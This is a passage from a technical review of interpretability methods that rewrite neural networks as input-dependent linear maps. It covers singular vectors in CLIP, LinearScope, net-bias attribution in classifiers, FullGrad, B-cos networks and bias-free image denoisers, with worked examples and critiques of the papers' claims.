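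All of those networks were fully connected. Praggastis and colleagues extend the conclusion to convolutional layers, arguing that the small matrix acts on a patch just as a fully connected layer acts on its whole input. The analogy is algebraically sound. Their evidence that it holds in practice is a set of heatmaps for one MNIST image, which show the signals weakening after the first layer's ReLU.

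### Singular vectors in CLIP

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) ran a test that the convolutional studies lack, but on a different kind of network. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they studied CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space so that a picture is near its caption. The version they used processes images with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses units called attention heads to move information between them. Each head has a value-output matrix that determines what information it moves, and they took the SVD of these matrices in the last four layers.

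The output singular vectors of a head can be projected into CLIP's shared image-text space, so the researchers could look for matching words. Their algorithm describes each vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases, favouring phrases that are related to one another. One vector matched "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and other phrases about red. Another matched "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to relate to pairs.

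The researchers then edited the model and tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead a classifier, for example when a land bird appears over water. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds, and the researchers set the corresponding singular values to zero. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of singular values at random lowered both figures slightly, which is good evidence that the chosen vectors carried information about backgrounds. Other edits had much smaller effects. Suppressing vectors linked to nudity and violence barely changed how often an unsafe text query retrieved safe images (29.3% before and 29.5% after), and boosting the vectors relevant to a classification task added at most one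 percentage point to accuracy.

The result doesn't transfer directly to convolutional networks. An attention head's output is added to a running sum without passing through a ReLU, so there is less reason than in a convolutional layer to analyze individual channels instead of singular directions. CLIP's text encoder also provides labels for directions, which an ordinary image classifier lacks. Even in CLIP, Gentile and colleagues note, the effect of an output direction depends not only on the weights but also on the attention scores and on how well the input matches the paired input direction. However, their editing test needs only an SVD and a random control, so researchers could run it on the small matrix of a convolutional layer.

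## Replaying a whole network as a linear system

Decomposing layers one at a time leaves out the ReLUs between them. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues kept the ReLUs and studied whole networks. They ran an image through a network, froze each nonlinearity in the state that image produced, and then sent other inputs through the frozen network. The frozen network, which they call a linear interpreter, consists of a linear map and the net bias for that image.

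### Freezing the decisions for one image

Networks usually process inputs in groups, called batches. The team's tool, LinearScope, replaces each nonlinear unit with a version that handles two batches side by side. The first batch holds the image under study, $x_0$, which the unit treats as usual. The second holds a probe, $x_1$, which can be any input the analyst likes, and the unit applies to it whatever decision it has just made for $x_0$. For a unit $h$, the two outputs are

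$$[\,y_0,\;y_1\,]=[\,h(x_0),\;D(x_0)\,x_1+c(x_0)\,].$$

$D$ and $c$ depend only on the image, so the second output is a linear function of the probe plus a constant. The only requirement is that the second output must equal the ordinary output when the probe is identical to the image.

For a ReLU, $D$ is a mask of ones and zeros. For max pooling, it selects the position in each window that held the largest value for the image, even if the probe has a larger value elsewhere in the window. Instance normalisation, which is common in networks that restyle pictures, subtracts the mean of a feature map and divides by its standard deviation. LinearScope normalises the probe with the mean and standard deviation of the image.

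Consider the three-number network from earlier, with a constant of −1 in each unit. On the input (3, 1, 2), only the first unit is on. With the units frozen in these states, a probe of zeros gives −1, which is the net bias. The probe (0, 1, 0) gives −2, because the frozen first unit computes 0 − 1 − 1 and passes the result on, where a normal ReLU would output 0. Subtracting the net bias leaves −1, the second entry of the effective row. The probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give 0 and −1, so the first and third entries are 1 and 0.

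An earlier version of the method stored the state of every ReLU and read it back for each probe. The team estimates that this takes 58 GB for the classifier VGG-19 and 4,147 GB for EDSR, a large network for enlarging images. Running both batches together avoids this storage because the method applies each ReLU's state immediately and then discards it.

### Freezing is not the same as a Taylor expansion

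A more familiar way to linearize a function is a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses the derivative at $x_0$ to find the best linear approximation nearby. The two methods give the same matrix for a ReLU network but different matrices for networks with smoother units.

In the unit $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, the sigmoid acts as a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1. At *z* = 2 the gate is at 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the gate gives the line 0.88*z*. The Taylor expansion gives 1.09*z* − 0.42, which is steeper because raising *z* also opens the gate further. Both lines pass through 1.76 at *z* = 2. At *z* = 2.1 the true output and the Taylor line are both 1.871, while the frozen line gives 1.850. Freezing assigns the whole output to the input, with no constant left over, but the Taylor line better predicts the effect of a small change.

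With instance normalisation, the Taylor expansion and the frozen version can have completely different matrices. The numbers (1, 3) have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the layer turns them into (−1, 1). It does the same to any other pair with the smaller number first. Small changes to the input therefore have no effect, and the Taylor expansion has a matrix of zeros and a constant of (−1, 1). The frozen version keeps the mean at 2 and the standard deviation at 1, so it only subtracts 2 from each number, and its matrix is the identity. If we double both numbers to get (2, 6), the frozen version gives (0, 4), while the real layer still gives (−1, 1).

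Navarrete Michelini and colleagues prefer freezing because they want to replay the network's decisions rather than approximate its behaviour for nearby inputs. This is sensible for describing one response, but it means that the frozen rows of a network with normalisation layers of this kind don't measure sensitivities.

Language models can also be replayed as linear systems. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) froze the normalisation, gates and attention weights of several models and reproduced their predicted output vectors with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision, which their ordinary Jacobians could not do. The frozen matrices had only a few large singular values, and many of the leading singular vectors matched words related to the predicted one. Each matrix holds only at the input that produced it, and the matrix for a nearby input would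 be very different.

### Reading a matrix that nobody has stored

For an image of ordinary size, the frozen matrix is far too big to write out, but probes can recover any part of it. A probe of zeros returns the net bias. A probe with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0 returns that pixel's column plus the net bias.

To get a row, we can use the gradient of a weighted sum of outputs with respect to the probe, which training software can compute. For a linear map, this gradient is $A_x^{T}q$, where $q$ holds the weights. If $q$ selects a single output pixel, the gradient is that pixel's row of $A_x$. For EDSR, one graphics card computed more than two such row or column images per second.

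Armenta checked that probing, differentiation and the formula for the net bias all agree to within rounding error. The network must be in evaluation mode, because during training many networks use dropout, which switches off units at random, so each pass would have a different mask.

Singular vectors take a few more steps. A matched pair $v$ and $u$ with singular value $\sigma$ satisfies

$$A_x v=\sigma u,\qquad A_x^{T}u=\sigma v.$$

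The paper misprints both relations, with σ on the wrong side. The team finds the leading pair by power iteration, which starts with a random image, sends it forward through $A_x$ and back through $A_x^{T}$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of the image along the *i*-th input direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the image gradually converges to the direction with the largest singular value.

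How quickly this happens depends on the gap between singular values. If the top two are 3 and 2, each round reduces the second direction's share relative to the first to 4/9 of its previous value, and ten rounds leave 0.03% of the original share. If they are 3 and 2.9, ten rounds leave about half. The team adds a momentum term, which uses the previous estimate to speed up the process.

To find the second pair, the team subtracts $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{T}$ from the map, a step called deflation, and runs the iteration again. The whole procedure only requires running the frozen network forwards and backwards. It works well for a few leading patterns but would be slow for computing a full spectrum.

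### In classifiers, the constants supply most of the score

The classifier's rows did not look like templates, meaning images that resemble the object being classified, and they contributed little to the scores. The team had guessed that the "cougar" row might resemble the cougar in the photograph, because multiplying an image by a similar one gives a large number.

Over 100 ImageNet validation images, the net bias supplied on average 78.5% of the score in AlexNet, 81.1% in ResNet-152, 84.3% in SqueezeNet 1.1, 85.5% in VGG-19, 91.6% in Inception v3 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. The matrix meant to explain the network therefore accounts for only about 5% of the score in DenseNet-161. The paper's main text states that the bias's share rises in architectures with better benchmark results, but its appendix reports this pattern only within the VGG and SqueezeNet families.

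*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, suggests why the constants' share is so large. The pixels' contribution has to pass through every mask in the network, and little of it gets through when few units in the deeper layers are on. A constant added late has to pass through only a few masks. Batch normalisation adds to the effect because its stored averages also act as constants, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* reports that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

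However, these percentages depend on what counts as a zero pixel. Image classifiers commonly receive pixels with the average colour already subtracted, so zero means average colour rather than black. If we write the input as $x=x'+m$, where $m$ is the average colour, then $A_xx+b_x=A_xx'+(A_xm+b_x)$, and part of the score moves into the constant without any change to the network. The classifier also picks the class with the highest score, so a constant that raises every class equally does not change the answer. A net bias that supplies 95% of the winning class's score may therefore supply much more or much less than 95% of that class's lead over the runner-up.

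For a single class, the net bias is one number, which doesn't show how much each layer contributed. The team therefore split it by layer, using the sum that defines $b_x$. In VGG-19, most of it came from the first two layers, where the amounts varied a lot between images, and from the three layers just before the fully connected ones. In VGG networks trained with batch normalisation, the main contribution came from just before the fully connected layers. Early layers respond to small patches and late ones to much of the image, so the team interprets the early layers' contributions as local evidence and the late layers' contributions as global evidence.

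The pattern did not hold under an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the pixels to cause a wrong answer. The layers then made large positive and negative contributions that differed from image to image.

### Pixel votes

The team also tried to trace the constants back to the image. It sent each layer's masked constants backwards through the transposed maps, added the resulting images to the matrix's contribution, and rescaled the total so that its pixels summed to the score. The results were noisy, with positive pixels next to negative ones and the largest values often outside the object.

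The team got clearer pictures by making one such image for every label and assigning each pixel to the label to which it contributed most. The pixels assigned to the winning label tended to cover the object, such as the distinctive features of a cougar or the whole of a vehicle. Some of the runner-up labels also made sense. For example, the pixels assigned to "digital clock" lay on a square plug that looks rather like one. After a successful attack, the pixels no longer contributed most to the correct label, but not many switched to the new one. The team suspects that they had scattered across all 1,000 classes.

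The network adds up each pixel's contribution to each class, so Navarrete Michelini and colleagues overstate the case when they present voting as the strategy that classifiers use. Suppose three pixels contribute 1, 1 and 0 to class A, and 0.9, 0.9 and 5 to class B. Voting would select class A, since two of the three pixels contribute more to it, but the network selects class B because its total is 6.8, compared with 2 for class A.

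The network also does not determine how to divide a constant among pixels, since a constant multiplies no pixel. Sending it backwards is one convention among many, which is why the total needs rescaling. In the formula as printed, the constants in the hidden layers produce the same backward image for every class, so differences between classes can come only from the effective row, the class's own constant and the rescaling. The matrix may therefore largely determine the shapes of the vote maps, even though it supplies so little of the score.

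### Localised patterns in super-resolution

The method works better on super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image, because the net bias is small there. Bicubic interpolation, the standard non-learned method, applies the same weights everywhere. Its singular vectors are waves that fill the image, much like those of a single convolutional layer.

By contrast, when EDSR enlarged an image fourfold, its leading input singular vectors were small patches of fine ripples, and the matching output vectors were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye, a nose or a corner. The pieces with the largest singular values were smooth and compact, while those with smaller values were more spread out and contained finer detail.

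The team compares these patterns to wavelets, or short bursts of waves, and to the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. All three are confined to one place, have an orientation and cover a limited band of frequencies. But the team made the comparison by eye, and training may not fully explain the resemblance. Each output pixel depends mostly on nearby input pixels, so if the gain is higher in some parts of the image than in others, the leading singular vectors will tend to be concentrated there. Testing an EDSR with random weights would help separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

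The comparison between trained networks is more convincing. The team ran the same analysis on a four-layer network of the kind used in programming tutorials, which produces visibly worse enlargements. On a photograph of a zebra, EDSR's output vectors followed visible parts of the animal, while a vector from the small network, centred on the same back leg, showed no clear feature. EDSR's columns follow the shapes in the picture so closely that a viewer can guess which pixel a column belongs to. The small network's columns change from place to place but don't clearly trace the shapes, and bicubic interpolation's columns are the same everywhere.

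### Copying in image translation

The third experiment used CycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of picture into another. In a version that turns photographs into Japanese woodblock prints, the row for an output pixel had large weights around the same position in the input, as expected. It also had large weights in a second area near the top of the photograph, the same area for pixels all over the image. The team concludes that CycleGAN takes texture from one fixed place and combines it with local detail everywhere else.

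In a version that turns photographs of building façades into coloured label maps, by contrast, the column of a single input pixel, typically at a corner or an edge, could cover an entire window-shaped box in the output. The team describes this as creating a template.

These are the paper's most interesting findings, because they suggest a procedure that would be hard to guess from the output. They are also where the difference between freezing and differentiating matters, because CycleGAN uses instance normalisation layers, which the team credits with carrying information across the whole image. The replay freezes the means and standard deviations, so a distant pixel in the probe can't alter them. Any distant weights in a row must therefore have come through the convolutions, and the replay omits whatever influence the real network passes through its normalisation statistics.

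The copying hypothesis would be easy to test by painting over the source area, running the unfrozen network, and checking whether the texture changes in the rest of the print.

### Do the pictures explain anything?

A vote map that outlines a cougar looks convincing partly because the viewer can already see where the cougar is. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues cite research showing that visually appealing explanations can mislead, and they acknowledge that they had not tested whether their pictures help people. They leave it to future work to test whether the pictures would help someone predict a network's failures.

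Another problem with classifiers is that the matrix accounts for so little of the score. Researchers have responded either by explicitly attributing part of the score to the constants or by building networks without constants.

### Giving the constants credit

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret, takes the first route. It begins by arguing that a saliency map, which assigns one importance score to each pixel, can't fully describe a class score. Within a linear region, the class score depends on one weight per pixel plus a constant, so an image of *D* pixels requires *D* + 1 numbers, but the map has only *D*.

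Srinivas and Fleuret turn this into an impossibility theorem. In general, no saliency map can both account for the network's output and depend only on the linear function the network applies at the input. They illustrate this with Integrated Gradients, which lacks the second property, and a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns (10, 6) to the point (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) to the point (1.5, 1.5). The first input ranks higher at (4, 4) and the second at (1.5, 1.5), although the function is $3x_1+x_2$ at both points.

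Their solution is to stop trying to fit everything into the pixels. The full-gradient representation lists the input gradient together with each constant's share of the net bias:

$$f(x)=\nabla_xf(x)^{T}x+\sum_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}\,b_j .$$

The full-gradient representation handles cases in which the gradient is uninformative. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) equals 1 at *x* = 2, but its gradient there is zero. The representation correctly assigns the entire output to the first constant.

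In a convolutional layer, the contributions of a filter's constant form a map, with one value for each position. Srinivas and Fleuret combine all these maps into one picture, called FullGrad. They take the absolute values in each map, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, enlarge the map to the size of the image and add the results.

FullGrad did well in two tests against other saliency methods. The first test blacked out the pixels of ImageNet photographs that each method ranked as least important, and FullGrad's choices changed the output of a VGG-16 the least. An earlier version of this test removed the most important pixels instead, but several methods then did no better than random removal, probably because black pixels create misleading edges. The second test removed each method's top-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained a classifier on what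 was left. The classifier's accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad.

These results support the picture, but it is no longer the exact decomposition, because taking absolute values discards the signs and rescaling discards the relative sizes of the maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* also points out that FullGrad omits the constants of the fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. FullGrad did poorly at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a task that requires signs, until Srinivas and Fleuret stopped taking absolute values and rescaling. They advise choosing the processing to suit the application, which requires knowing what a good explanation looks like before making one.

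Even in the exact version, a large contribution from a constant shows that a unit was on and that later layers used it, but not what in the image turned it on.

### Building networks without constants

The second route changes the network. Researchers who work on denoisers simply remove the constants. For classifiers this isn't enough, because the rows remain hard to read. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, set out to make them readable by replacing the linear operation inside each layer. An ordinary unit computes $w^{T}x$. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, which gives $\hat w$, and computes

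$$\hat w^{T}x\;\cdot\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and *B* is a number that the designer chooses, often 2. With *B* = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger *B*, it suppresses inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

For example, let $\hat w$ = (1, 0) and *x* = (3, 4). The input has length 5, and the cosine of its angle with the weights is 0.6. A linear unit outputs 3, and a B-cos unit with *B* = 2 outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An input pointing along the weights would produce 5, the largest output possible for an input of that length.

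The extra factor makes the layer nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLUs. Freezing the factor turns the layer into a matrix, here the row (0.6, 0). Multiplying the layers' matrices together gives $f(x)=W(x)\,x$ for the whole network, with no constant term.

The rows are readable because the output is capped. Training raises the score of the correct class, and a unit can approach its maximum only if its weights point in the same direction as its input, so the weights come to resemble the patterns that identify a class. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the approach to networks that process graphs, notes that the frozen weights of a ReLU network don't generally have this meaning.

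The first B-cos versions of four standard networks had ImageNet accuracies between 1.9 points below and 0.6 points above the originals, and took up to 60% longer to train and run. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many more designs. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.2 points below the original under standard training, while the B-cos version of the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 5.0 points below under a longer training schedule.

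The test of these explanations used a grid of nine images of different classes and measured how much of the positive credit for each class fell on the right image. Spreading the credit evenly would score 11%. The matrix of a B-cos ResNet-152 scored 91.3%. Integrated Gradients scored 57.7% on the same network and 27.4% on an ordinary ResNet-152. So the matrix's rows point to the right object, but the test doesn't show whether they reflect the right features of it.

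Their experiments also indicate that constants are not essential to the task, even when they dominate a trained network's scores. From their accuracy figures, ordinary classifiers trained without constants lost between 0.8 points of accuracy (VGG-11) and 7.3 points (ResNet-101). DenseNet-161, in which the constants had supplied 95% of the score, lost 5.7 points.

They then kept the constants in small B-cos ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and looked at the top class's lead over the runner-up, which matters more than the score itself. With batch or instance normalisation, the constants made up most of the lead. With layer normalisation they mattered little, and with position normalisation, which works across the channels at each position, they seemed to favour the runner-up. An analyst therefore can't assume that the constants cancel out between classes.

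Removing the constants doesn't always eliminate their effect. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image as a substitute for the constants. The edges gave every class a high score, and features of the recognised object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The matrix represented this accurately, but the pictures highlighted image borders instead of objects. Subtracting the average row over all classes made the pictures readable again.

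"Complete" also means only that the row multiplied by the input gives the output. In the example above, the frozen row (0.6, 0) gives the second input no weight, yet raising that input from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.54, because it turns *x* further away from the weights. The derivative at the original input is (0.984, −0.288), and multiplied by that input it also gives exactly 1.8. Both rows account for the full output, but only the derivative indicates how the output will respond to a small change.

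Other groups have since built on the idea. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies it to image generators. *FaCT* (2025) combines it with a method for finding concepts inside a network, so that one can compute exactly how much each concept contributes to the output.

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so in *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted existing networks instead. An ordinary network is already a B-cos network with *B* = 1 and constants, so they removed the constants, raised *B* to 2 and continued training. Training a DenseNet-121 from scratch took 4.7 times as long as converting one to the same accuracy. After one pass through the training data, the converted networks' rows already looked much like those of the original B-cos networks. Before this extra training, the rows were hard to interpret, even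 when displayed in the same way. The readable rows are therefore a property of the converted network and don't explain how the network worked before conversion.

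## Image denoisers without additive constants

Removing the additive constants from an image denoiser barely reduces its performance. Its rows are recognisable filters, and the network works on much heavier noise than it was trained on. In an ordinary classifier, the same change lowers accuracy and leaves the rows hard to interpret.

Mohan and colleagues trained denoisers on photographs with artificial noise added. A noisy image is *y* = *x* + *n*, where *x* is the clean image and *n* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so noise with σ = 10 is faint and noise with σ = 90 hides most of the detail. Training minimises the mean squared error between the output *f*(*y*) and *x*, and the network does not receive σ as an input.

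### Constants outside the training range

The first network they examined was DnCNN, a standard denoiser with 20 convolutional layers. They split its output into the matrix part, $A_yy$, and the net bias, $b_y$. When the network was trained on noise levels from 0 to 100, the net bias was small across that range. When the training noise went up to only 55 or 30, the net bias was small up to that level and grew rapidly above it. Above that level, the network also removed much less noise than was present.

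They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, and retrained the network. With training noise of σ between 0 and 10, the ordinary DnCNN did badly on an image with σ = 90, while the bias-free version denoised it about as well as the best methods of the time. Three other designs behaved the same way on 68 test photographs.

Inside the training range, the two kinds of network performed equally well. Herbreteau, Moebel and Kervrann (2023) later confirmed this on two other architectures in *Normalization-Equivariant Neural Networks with Application to Image Denoising*. Removing the constants changed the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by at most 0.05 decibels (dB). PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/error) dB, where the error is the mean squared error per pixel, so halving the error adds about 3 dB.

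Bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also handled uniformly distributed noise. But when Mohan and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and blur together, leaving out the constants didn't help with amounts of blur that were absent from training.

### The scaling property

A bias-free ReLU network satisfies *f*(*ay*) = *a f*(*y*) for every *a* ≥ 0. To see why, write the network as

$$f(y)=W_L\,R(W_{L-1}\cdots R(W_1y)),$$

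where *R* is the ReLU. Multiplying a number by a positive *a* doesn't change its sign, so *R*(*az*) = *aR*(*z*), and for *a* = 0 both sides are zero. A matrix also lets the factor through, since $W(az)=aWz$. We can therefore move *a* outwards past $W_1$, past the first ReLU, past $W_2$ and so on, until it stands in front of the whole network. Additive constants would block this at the first layer, because $W_1(ay)+b_1$ is not *a* times $W_1y+b_1$.

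For positive *a*, every unit also stays on or off as before, so $A_{ay}=A_y$. Differentiating *f*(*ay*) = *a f*(*y*) with respect to *a* gives $A_{ay}\,y$ on the left and *f*(*y*) on the right, and therefore

$$f(y)=A_y\,y .$$

This is weaker than linearity, which would also require *f*(*y* + *z*) = *f*(*y*) + *f*(*z*). The three-number network from earlier has no constants and computes the largest entry minus the smallest. It gives 2 for both (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), but 0 instead of 4 for their sum, (4, 4, 4). The scaling rule doesn't hold for negative factors either, since multiplying (3, 1, 2) by −1 gives an output of 2 instead of −2.

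The distinction matters here because a noisy image $y$ is the sum of a clean image $x$ and noise $n$. The split $A_y(x+n)=A_yx+A_yn$ is exact, but the matrix $A_y$ depends on the noise as well as the clean image, so $A_yx$ is not the network's output for the clean image.

### Why scaling helps, and in which direction

Herbreteau and colleagues explain the robustness with one line of algebra. If a network has the scaling property, then

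$$f(x+\lambda n)=\lambda\,f(x/\lambda+n).$$

If *n* has σ = 10 and λ = 9, denoising a photograph at σ = 90 is the same as dimming it to a ninth of its brightness, denoising it at σ = 10 and multiplying the result by 9. The dimming brings the noise back inside the training range. The picture is still faint compared with the noise, so the task is no easier, but the network may have been trained on similar images.

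Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, measured how much training at one noise level carries over to another. They scored each patch by the size of the noise relative to the patch's overall variation, because a nearly flat patch with light noise can be as hard to clean as a textured patch with heavy noise. The middle 95% of scores at σ = 10 covered 88% of the patches at σ = 50, but the middle 95% at σ = 50 covered only 19% of the patches at σ = 10.

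So training on light noise prepares a network for heavy noise much better than the reverse. Herbreteau and colleagues trained a bias-free network only at σ = 25 and gave it an image with σ = 5. The network made the image worse, lowering its PSNR from 34.15 dB to 30.56 dB. Scaling the noise up to the training level also multiplies the image's contrast by five, which can push pixels far outside the range the network was trained on. Mohan and colleagues used training ranges that started at zero, so every unfamiliar noise level they tested was heavier than those in training.

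Herbreteau and colleagues fixed this by also requiring that adding a constant to every input pixel change every output pixel by the same amount. They made each filter's weights sum to one and replaced the ReLUs with units that sort pairs of numbers. On the same image, this network reached 36.72 dB.

Saied and Fleuret get both properties without touching the network's insides. For an image with mean *m* and standard deviation *c*, they compute

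$$f(y)=c\;g\!\left(\frac{y-m}{c}\right)+m,$$

where *g* can be any network. They wrapped an ordinary DnCNN in this way, with its constants still in place, and it was about as robust to unfamiliar noise as a network redesigned layer by layer. This suggests that constants aren't harmful in themselves. The wrapper multiplies whatever *g* adds by *c*, so the contribution of the constants grows and shrinks with the contrast of the image. The trouble seems to come from constants of a fixed size, which suit only the noise levels used in training.

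### Rows as filters that stop at edges

Mohan and colleagues displayed the rows of $A_y$, their adaptive filters, as images for a few output pixels at several noise levels. The filters have both positive and negative weights. In a smooth area, the weights spread over the surrounding pixels, so the network averages many of them and the noise largely cancels. Near an edge, the weights stay on the output pixel's side, which removes noise without blurring the edge.

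The weights also spread further as the noise increases. The Wiener filter, a classical method, does this too, but it uses the same weights everywhere in the image. A bias-free network adapts them to each pixel, as hand-designed edge-preserving filters do. It learned to do this from training alone.

The network does not receive σ as an input, so it must infer the noise level from the image. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) reports that such "blind" denoisers perform as well as networks that are given the noise level. Because $A_{ay}=A_y$, a bias-free network applies the same filters to a noisy picture and to a dimmed copy of it, so the filters can depend on σ only relative to the strength of the picture.

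Mohan and colleagues state that the weights in each row sum to one, so each row takes an average. The scaling property doesn't guarantee this. Herbreteau and colleagues measured the sums for two pixels in their own bias-free network and got 0.99 and 1.00 at the training noise level, but 0.94 and 0.99 at a lower one. A sum of 0.94 would darken a flat area by 6%.

### A subspace for each image

The singular value decomposition shows what the filters do together. Mohan and colleagues computed it for patches of 40 by 40 pixels (1,600 dimensions). For ten photographs with σ = 50, most singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most of the possible patterns in its input.

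For the singular values that weren't negligible, the input and output vectors were nearly the same, so the network returns each of these patterns multiplied by a gain. If all the gains were exactly 1 or 0, the matrix would be a projection that keeps everything within one set of patterns, called the signal subspace, and removes everything at right angles to it. Wavelet denoising, the leading approach of the 1990s, works similarly, but with patterns its designers chose in advance.

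When the singular vectors were displayed as images, those with sizeable singular values contained features of the photograph, while those with singular values near zero looked like noise. The noise is weaker evidence than the features. The singular values near zero are nearly equal, so the choice of vectors for them is arbitrary, and they would probably look like noise whatever the network had learned.

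"Projection" is also only an approximate description. In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) built a denoiser without additive constants whose Jacobian is exactly symmetric by design. For one small photograph with noise of σ = 50, the Jacobian's three largest eigenvalues were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03. The network therefore amplified some large-scale features to more than twice their strength in the noisy image, which no projection can do.

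To measure the size of the signal subspace, Mohan and colleagues defined the effective dimensionality

$$d=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

For a fixed matrix, *d* is the total noise variance that gets through, divided by the noise variance per pixel. A projection onto 100 patterns has *d* = 100, while a matrix with 100 gains of 0.5 has *d* = 25, because partly retained patterns count for less than fully retained ones.

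On average, *d* fell about as 1/σ, so doubling the noise roughly halved the number of patterns the network kept. This can't hold at very low noise, because 1/σ grows without limit and a patch has only 1,600 dimensions.

At noise levels from 10 to 100, the subspace spanned by the first *d* singular vectors contained almost all of the clean image, measured by squared pixel values. The subspaces were also largely nested, with more than 95% of the subspace at a higher noise level lying inside the one at σ = 10. A *d*-dimensional subspace would contain only a fraction *d*/1,600 of a random direction, so the larger size of the low-noise subspace doesn't fully explain this overlap. As the noise increases, the network seems to drop some of the patterns it used at lower noise rather than use new ones.

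### Why the error grows as σ

These measurements lead to a prediction about accuracy. The squared error, summed over the pixels and averaged over the noise, is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{MSE}&=\mathbb{E}\,\|A_y(x+n)-x\|^2\\&\approx\mathbb{E}\,\|A_yn\|^2\\&\approx\sigma^2d\\&\approx\alpha\sigma .\end{aligned}$$

The first approximation assumes that the matrix barely changes the clean image, so $A_yx\approx x$. The second treats $A_y$ as fixed, so random noise has total variance σ²*d* after passing through it. The last substitutes the measured relation *d* ≈ α/σ, where α is a constant.

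The error grows only as σ, because the network keeps fewer patterns when there is more noise. If it always projected onto the same subspace, *d* would be constant and the error would grow as σ².

If the mean squared error grows in proportion to σ, plotting the PSNR of the output against the PSNR of the noisy image gives a line with slope 1/2. This is because multiplying σ by 10 lowers the input PSNR by 20 dB but the output PSNR by only 10 dB. Projecting onto a fixed subspace would give a slope of 1. Mohan and colleagues found a slope consistent with 1/2, even for networks trained only on noise with σ between 0 and 10.

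Figures from Saied and Fleuret provide another check. They trained versions of DnCNN with the scaling property, each at a single noise level, and tested each version at the same level. The output PSNR was 33.51 dB at σ = 10, 29.12 dB at σ = 25 and 26.12 dB at σ = 50. From σ = 10 to σ = 50, the input PSNR falls by 13.98 dB and the output PSNR by 7.39 dB, a slope of 0.53.

### Testing the derivation

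The right slope doesn't prove that the derivation is sound, and both of its approximations are doubtful.

Mohan and colleagues support the first by pointing out that the clean image lies almost wholly in the subspace. But even a small part outside it can matter. Suppose a patch has a mean brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. Its squared pixel values average 120² + 30² = 15,300, and a single flat grey pattern accounts for 94% of that. Losing 1% of the total would add a squared error of 153 per pixel. A PSNR of 26.12 dB at σ = 50 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 159. So a subspace could contain 99% of the clean image, and the missing 1% could still account for nearly all of the network's error.

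A simpler model shows how much signal a good denoiser should lose. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, consider a denoiser with a fixed set of patterns at right angles to one another. It may choose the gain of each pattern with perfect knowledge of the clean image. If the image contains an amount *c* of a pattern and the denoiser applies a gain λ, the expected error for that pattern is

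$$(1-\lambda)^2c^2+\lambda^2\sigma^2 .$$

The first term is lost signal and the second is noise that gets through. The best gain is λ = *c*²/(*c*² + σ²). For a pattern as strong as the noise, the best gain is 1/2, and the denoiser loses σ²/4 of signal and lets through σ²/4 of noise. So for patterns near the noise level, the lost signal matters as much as the noise that gets through.

To get an error that grows as σ, let the strengths fall off as *c*ₖ = *C*/*k*, so that the tenth pattern is a tenth as strong as the first. About *C*/σ patterns are then stronger than the noise, which reproduces the 1/σ law. Adding up each of the two terms over all the patterns, with integrals in place of sums, gives π*C*σ/4. In this model, the derivation by Mohan and colleagues therefore leaves out half of the error. That fraction is the same at every noise level, so the slope of 1/2 is unchanged. The model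 also suggests that the slope comes from how quickly the strengths of the patterns in photographs fall off.

The second approximation fails because $A_y$ depends on the noise. Consider a bias-free network that finds the largest of 1,600 pixels, copies it to the first output pixel and sets the others to zero. A ReLU network can do this exactly. Its matrix contains a single 1, so *d* = 1 and the formula predicts that noise of total variance σ² gets through. Given pure noise, however, the network always picks the largest value, so the average squared output is more than ten times σ². A trained denoiser is unlikely to behave this way, but *d* alone can't rule out a milder version of the problem. A direct test would apply each $A_y$ to the noise in its own input and then to fresh noise, and compare the results.

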